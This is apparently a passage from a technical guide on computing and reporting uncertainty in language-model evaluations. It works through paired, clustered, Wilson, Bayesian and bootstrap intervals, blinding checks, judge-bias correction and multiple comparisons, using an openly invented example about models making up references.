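If models do the scoring, people should score a sample of the same answers without seeing the models' verdicts. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) did this for three OpenAI models that judged whether a text was a genuine follow-up to a conversation. On the harder of two sets of examples, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the human annotators 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 67% for the smaller nano version. The largest model was therefore not the best judge for this task. Over both sets, mini agreed with people on 90.5% of the yes-or-no decisions but on only 58.5% of the more detailed labels, so the check supports using it only for the yes-or-no decisions.

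The sample for the running example needs enough answers with made-up references from each model. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 30 with made-up references. If the judge caught 24 of those, its catch rate would be 80%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 90%, which is too wide to show whether the judge treats A and B alike. The user can narrow this interval by sampling more heavily from the answers the judge flagged, then weighting the results to match the full set. The user still needs to sample the unflagged answers, because they contain all the made-up references the judge missed.

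### Testing whether the blinding held

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, compared a model trained on simulated psychiatric interviews with the same model before that training. In 60 matched pairs of text conversations, psychiatrists played the same patient with both models. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored de-identified transcripts. Neither group knew which model was in each conversation. The trained model scored higher in 46 pairs, or 77% (interval 64% to 87%).

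The transcripts still differed noticeably in length. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per conversation and the untrained one took eight, so anyone who read a few could have sorted them into two groups. Shortening the long ones would have been unfair, because the largest gains were in taking the patient's history, which requires asking questions. When a difference that reveals the model is also part of its performance, the evaluator can't remove it but can measure how well the judges could tell the models apart.

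The usual check is to ask the judges to guess the source of each answer. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, a study of advice about glucose readings. Three diabetes clinicians rated each of 288 answers, half written by clinicians and half by an AI system, and recorded who they thought wrote it. The researchers compared these guesses with chance.

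After scoring, the judges in the running example could guess "A" or "B" for each of 100 answers, 50 from each model. If they are right 70 times, the 95% interval for their accuracy is 60% to 78%. This excludes the 50% expected from chance, so the blinding has failed. It has also failed if they are right only 30 times, because they can tell the models apart but have swapped the names. If they are right 50 times, the interval is about 40% to 60%, so they may still have a modest ability to tell the models apart. These intervals assume independent guesses, so the 100 answers should be on different questions and split among several judges.

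A failed check doesn't prove that the scores are biased. Judges who believe that B invents more references may guess "B" whenever they find an invented reference, and they will often be right if B is worse. Asking judges why they made each guess helps to distinguish this from recognition by style. If they mention a greeting or a layout, the user can remove it and have new judges rescore the answers. If they mention the false references, there is nothing to remove, and the user should report the guesses and rely more on the database lookup.

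Model names should stay hidden until the scores and exclusions are final and any disagreements are settled. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose a way to prove this to outsiders. Before learning the model's name, the judge publishes a hash of the score combined with a secret random number. Afterwards, the judge publishes the score and the number so that anyone can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, someone could find the score by hashing every possible one, because there are so few. Their pilot is weak evidence that names matter, since only 3 of its 36 main comparisons passed the 5% threshold and about two would do so by chance, but the locking method doesn't depend on that result. They record the hashes on a blockchain, but for a study by one person, a dated hash of the whole score file in a public registry would be enough.

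## Calculating and reporting the interval

The user now has 2,000 scored answers. Model A made up a reference in 12% of its answers and Model B in 17%, a difference of five percentage points. The interval around that difference depends on which results the user treats as independent, so the same data can give an interval that includes zero or one that excludes it. All figures for A and B are again invented.

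### Miller's formulas

Miller set out the standard formulas for model evaluations in 2024. They start from one score per question. With five runs, that score is the share of the five answers that contain a made-up reference. The standard error of a model's average score is then:

standard error = s / √N

Here N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question scores, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. If each question has a single run scored 0 or 1, with an average score of p, then s/√N is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)/N).

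When models A and B answer the same questions, the user subtracts A's score from B's on each question and applies the same formula to the 200 differences. This gives the standard error of the *paired difference*.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. When they come in groups, such as several questions on one topic, Miller uses a *clustered* standard error:

standard error = (1/N) × √(sum over topics of (sum of the topic's deviations)²)

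A deviation is the gap on one question minus the average gap. If the five deviations on a topic are all +10 points, they add up to 50, and the topic contributes 50 squared, or 2,500, to the sum. If they are a mix of +10 and −10, they mostly cancel and the topic contributes little. The standard error therefore grows when questions on the same topic tend to deviate in the same direction.

Miller reports standard errors for Anthropic models calculated both ways. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points with the questions treated as independent and 1.34 with them grouped by passage, a ratio of about 3. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in ten languages, but only 1.1 for RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. These ratios are for one model's score. The effect on a difference between two models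 may be smaller, because a passage that is equally hard for both cancels out.

### One difference, four intervals

The simplest calculation treats each model's 1,000 answers as independent. The standard error of the difference is √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.17 × 0.83/1,000), or 1.57 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of +1.9 to +8.1 points. This interval is too narrow for a claim about other questions, because five answers to the same question tend to be alike.

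Averaging each question's five runs first corrects this. If the question scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 for A and 0.28 for B, the standard error is √(0.25²/200 + 0.28²/200), or 2.65 points, and the interval is −0.2 to +10.2. A's 1,000 answers predict its rate on other questions only about as precisely as 340 single answers to different questions would.

That interval is wider than it needs to be because it doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. If the 200 gaps have a standard deviation of 0.30, the paired standard error is 0.30/√200, or 2.12 points, and the interval is +0.8 to +9.2. Pairing narrows the interval when the same questions are hard for both models. These invented figures imply a correlation of 0.36 between A's and B's question scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations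 of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. At 0.7, the user's interval would shrink to +2.1 to +7.9.

The last step accounts for the questions being grouped into 40 topics. If B is much worse than A on one question about medieval trade, it is probably worse on the other four too. Suppose the gaps on two questions from the same topic have a correlation of 0.2. With five questions per topic, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), or 1.34, to 2.85 points. The interval is now −0.6 to +10.6, and the 200 questions provide as much information as 111 independent ones.

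If the claim is about new topics, which is the claim the user cares about, the right interval is the one that allows for topics. The 40 topics are then a sample, and another 40 could have suited B better or worse. With only 40 topics, a multiplier of 2.02 is slightly better than 1.96. It comes from the *t distribution*, which allows for having estimated the spread from a small sample, and it gives an interval of −0.8 to +10.8.

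Narrower claims have narrower intervals. If the claim is only about new questions on the same 40 topics, differences between topics no longer add uncertainty. If it is only about the exact 200 questions, the only remaining uncertainty is the variation between runs, estimated at 1.11 points from the pilot's within-item variances.

| Calculation | Claim it suits | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
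| All runs independent | None of these | 1.57 | +1.9 to +8.1 |
| Question scores, unpaired | New questions, if each model had answered its own set | 2.65 | −0.2 to +10.2 |
| Paired differences | New questions, if the test questions were unrelated | 2.12 | +0.8 to +9.2 |
| Paired, grouped by topic | Questions on new topics | 2.85 | −0.6 to +10.6 |
| Paired, topics fixed | New questions on the same 40 topics | 1.90 | +1.3 to +8.7 |
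| Variation between runs only | These 200 questions | 1.11 | +2.8 to +7.2 |

The user therefore has good evidence that B makes up more references on these questions, and weaker evidence that it would do so on new topics. Several of these intervals exclude zero and others don't, so the user should choose the claim and the calculation before seeing the scores.

### When the usual formula fails

The multiplier 1.96 relies on the *central limit theorem*, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. With few results, the curve can be a poor fit. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out an extreme case. If a model makes no errors on 30 questions, the error rate p is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Taken literally, that interval would mean 30 good answers prove that the model never fails. With one error in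 30, the interval runs from −3% to 10%, even though an error rate can't be negative.

*Wilson's method*, published in 1927, avoids both problems. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of from the observed one. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

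With no errors in 30, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(N + z²), or 11.4%. With one error in 30, the interval is 0.6% to 16.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often this matters by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. With few questions, the intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate much less often than they should have. Wilson's intervals did well. The exact method, which this report used earlier for single prompts, was safe but produced wider intervals than necessary.

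Paired comparisons can fail in the same way. If A and B get the same result on each of 30 questions, every gap is zero and so is the standard error. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that a measured standard error of zero does not prove that the true variance is zero. The Bonett-Price interval, for questions scored 0 or 1, adds two imaginary questions, one that only A fails and one that only B fails. For 30 identical results, it gives a difference of zero, plus or minus 8.7 points.

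### Choosing a method

#### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Wilson's method can be done on a calculator and suits a single rate with one run per question. It assumes independent results, so grouped questions require an adjustment. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) tested such an adjustment on data with several texts from each person. Wilson intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time once the calculation used the equivalent number of independent texts and allowed for the small number of people.

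A *Bayesian* interval starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, no errors in 30 gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 11.2%, almost the same as Wilson's. Unlike the earlier intervals, this one has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided the prior is acceptable. A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is worse than the other. With a flat prior, the user's difference of 5 points and standard error of 2.85 give a 96% probability that B is worse on new topics. That may be more useful for a decision than knowing that the interval just includes zero.

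The results depend on the prior, especially when there is little data. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the main tests drew the true rates from the method's own prior. They report that with mismatched priors its coverage generally stayed at least as good as the usual formula's. For grouped questions, a Bayesian model that included the groups was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size.

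Newer evidence goes against Bowyer and colleagues' recommendation for paired questions scored 0 or 1. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared many methods on simulated scores and on small samples from real benchmarks. The Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method, produced fewer false alarms and ran much faster. Bowyer and colleagues instead averaged the coverage error over many true rates, but a user who doesn't know which case applies has reason to care about the worst one.

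#### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For the running example, it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200 in the test, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, draw five of A's five runs in the same way, and five of B's. Always take both models' runs from the same question, to keep the pairing.
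3. Calculate the difference between B's and A's rates in this new sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the differences, and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If the claim is about new topics, step 1 has to draw 40 whole topics instead of 200 questions. Drawing from the pool of 2,000 runs would repeat the mistake of treating every run as independent.

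Step 2 makes the interval a little too wide in principle, because the differences between question scores already include the variation between runs. In the running example, it adds about 10% to the standard error. The extra width can be useful when there are few groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* found that with 20 people, intervals made by drawing whole people covered the true value 91.7% of the time, while intervals made by drawing people and then their texts covered it 94.7% of the time. With 200 questions and no topics, the user could leave out step 2 and keep all five runs of each question.

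The bootstrap's main advantage is that it works for almost any measure. If the user wants the share of B's references that are false, the formula for an average doesn't directly apply, because the number of references varies between answers, but only step 3 of the bootstrap changes. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions. It can also mislead on small tests. Arawjo found most versions overconfident below 100 questions, and on paired questions scored 0 or 1, no version reached the right coverage even at 100. If a model makes no errors in 30, every new sample also has no errors, so the interval again has no width.

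#### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model*, also known as a mixed model, estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST applied this approach to 22 language models on three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated scores were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for performance on similar questions were narrower. Evaluators can also use the difficulty estimates to find faulty questions. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, and NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these against the data.

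*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to extend Miller's formulas to more than two language models. The first version of this model included the subject of each question but not the question itself, so it lost the benefit of pairing. Adding the question reduced the standard error of a difference from 1.57 points to 1.30.

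His final version still wouldn't suit a claim about new topics, because it assumes that a hard topic is equally hard for every model. The user in the example would need to add a term that lets the gap between A and B vary by topic. Without that term, the interval would be close to the paired one that ignored topics.

For 200 questions and 40 topics, Miller's paired and clustered formula with the t multiplier is enough, and the bootstrap over topics is a good check. A hierarchical model is more worthwhile when there are many language models to compare, answers are missing, or particular questions are of interest. Software can do most of the arithmetic. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that turns a table of question scores into intervals and paired tests, and Arawjo offers another, evalstats, for small samples. Neither can group questions by topic unless the user records which questions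 share one.

### Reading intervals correctly

#### Standard errors drawn as error bars

Charts often show bars that extend one standard error either side of a score. Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time and is about half as wide as a 95% interval. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that readers treat a gap between two such bars as near-certain evidence of a real difference. It reports that when leading AI companies show error bars, they mostly plot standard errors, often without a clear label.

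In the running example, bars of one standard error would run from 10.2% to 13.8% for A and from 15.0% to 19.0% for B. These bars do not overlap, yet the unpaired 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

#### Overlapping intervals

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two models don't differ because their 95% intervals overlap. From the same question scores, A's interval is 8.5% to 15.5% and B's is 13.1% to 20.9%. These overlap, but the paired interval for the difference, +0.8 to +9.2, excludes zero. Checking for overlap is too strict even without pairing. According to the blog post, when two 95% intervals just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

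To compare two models, readers need an interval for the difference between their scores. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' test of programming agents, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% (interval about 43% to 50%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% (about 36% to 44%). These intervals overlap, but the paired difference was 6.5 points with an interval of 1.6 to 10.5, which excludes zero.

#### "No significant difference"

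The user's interval for new topics, −0.6 to +10.6, includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The interval also includes a difference of ten points, so this result doesn't show that the models are equal.

Showing that two models are practically equal requires an *equivalence test*. The evaluator decides in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the whole interval lies within that margin. The standard version uses a 90% interval, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test to look for changes in models' behaviour.

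If the margin is five points and the models are truly equal, the user needs about 310 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing it, or about 555 if each topic has five related questions. In a large enough test, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, an interval of +0.5 to +2.0 points would show that B is worse than A, but by less than the margin.

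#### Many models at once

Ten models form 45 pairs. Even if all ten are equally good, when every pair is tested at the 5% level, about two will appear to differ on average (45 × 0.05 = 2.25).

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models, which form six pairs, and found at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulations. Independent tests would have given 26%, but pairs that share a model tend to produce false differences together. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 4%.

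He then compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three did after correction. One of those three narrowly missed the threshold when he used the hierarchical model instead of paired tests, so even a corrected ranking can depend on which reasonable method is used.

For 45 pairs, the Bonferroni correction widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.26 standard errors. *Holm's method* controls the same risk and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It tests the strongest result at 5% divided by 45, the next at 5% divided by 44, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The simplest remedy is to make fewer comparisons. Someone deciding whether to replace a current model only needs to compare it with the nine alternatives, which takes nine comparisons instead of 45. The user in the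 running example named a single main comparison in advance, so that comparison needs no correction.

### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals cover chance variation in the choice of questions, in the runs or in both. They don't cover the choice of prompt wording or judge, a judge who misses more of A's false references than B's, or a server change halfway through the study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

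The user can correct for one of these errors, a biased judge, if people have scored a random sample of the same answers. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score in the sample. Suppose the judge flags made-up references in 17% of B's answers, and in the sample people find them at a rate two percentage points higher than the judge does. The corrected rate is 19%, and its interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

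This step is necessary even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations of scores on a five-point scale, ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false alarms when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias shows up as a significant difference. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

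No formula can correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, such as one that covers only topics the user knows well. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that only 17% of 445 papers introducing benchmarks used any random sampling. At least 27% relied wholly or partly on whatever data was easy to obtain.

### Reporting the result

A results table for the running example could look like this. The standard errors and the interval for new topics account for the grouping of questions by topic, assuming the same within-topic correlation of 0.2 for each model's own scores.

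| Measure | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a made-up reference | 12.0% | 17.0% | +5.0 points |
| Standard error, grouped by topic | 2.37 | 2.66 | 2.85 |
| 95% interval, new topics | 7.4% to 16.6% | 11.8% to 22.2% | −0.6 to +10.6 |
| 95% interval, these 200 questions | 10.6% to 13.4% | 15.4% to 18.6% | +2.8 to +7.2 |
| Questions / topics / runs per question | 200 / 40 / 5 | 200 / 40 / 5 | Paired by question |

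The user could write: "The share of answers with made-up references was 5.0 percentage points higher for B than for A. On these 200 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is 2.8 to 7.2 points. For new topics, it is −0.6 to 10.6 points, so B may be much worse than A or about the same."

Along with the table, the report should give:

- the snapshots, providers, settings and dates of testing;
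- where the questions came from, and why the user chose this number of questions and runs;
- the target of inference, and whether the calculation treats runs, questions or topics as independent;
- the method behind each interval, with a label on every error bar;
- how many comparisons the user made, which of them were planned, and any correction;
- the margin for equivalence, if the report claims that two models are equal;
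- how many runs failed or were left out, and how much they could change the result;
- who or what scored the answers, whether the scoring was blinded, and how well the judges agreed;
- the score of every question for every model.

Other people can use the score for each question to check the calculation and to make a paired comparison with a model tested later on the same questions. If they have only the published averages and standard errors, they have to use the wider unpaired interval.

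Published work often lacks even the basic items. In a survey by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey counted any such method, whether or not it suited the data, so the share that would meet the full list must be smaller. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The survey also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, and it can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

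In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals, and to use a power calculation to choose the number of questions where possible. NIST's February 2026 report recommends stating whether a score describes the test questions or the wider population, and disclosing the assumptions behind the analysis. In January 2026, NIST opened a separate draft for comment through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three main sections covers analysing and reporting results, and NIST intends the draft's practices to be voluntary.
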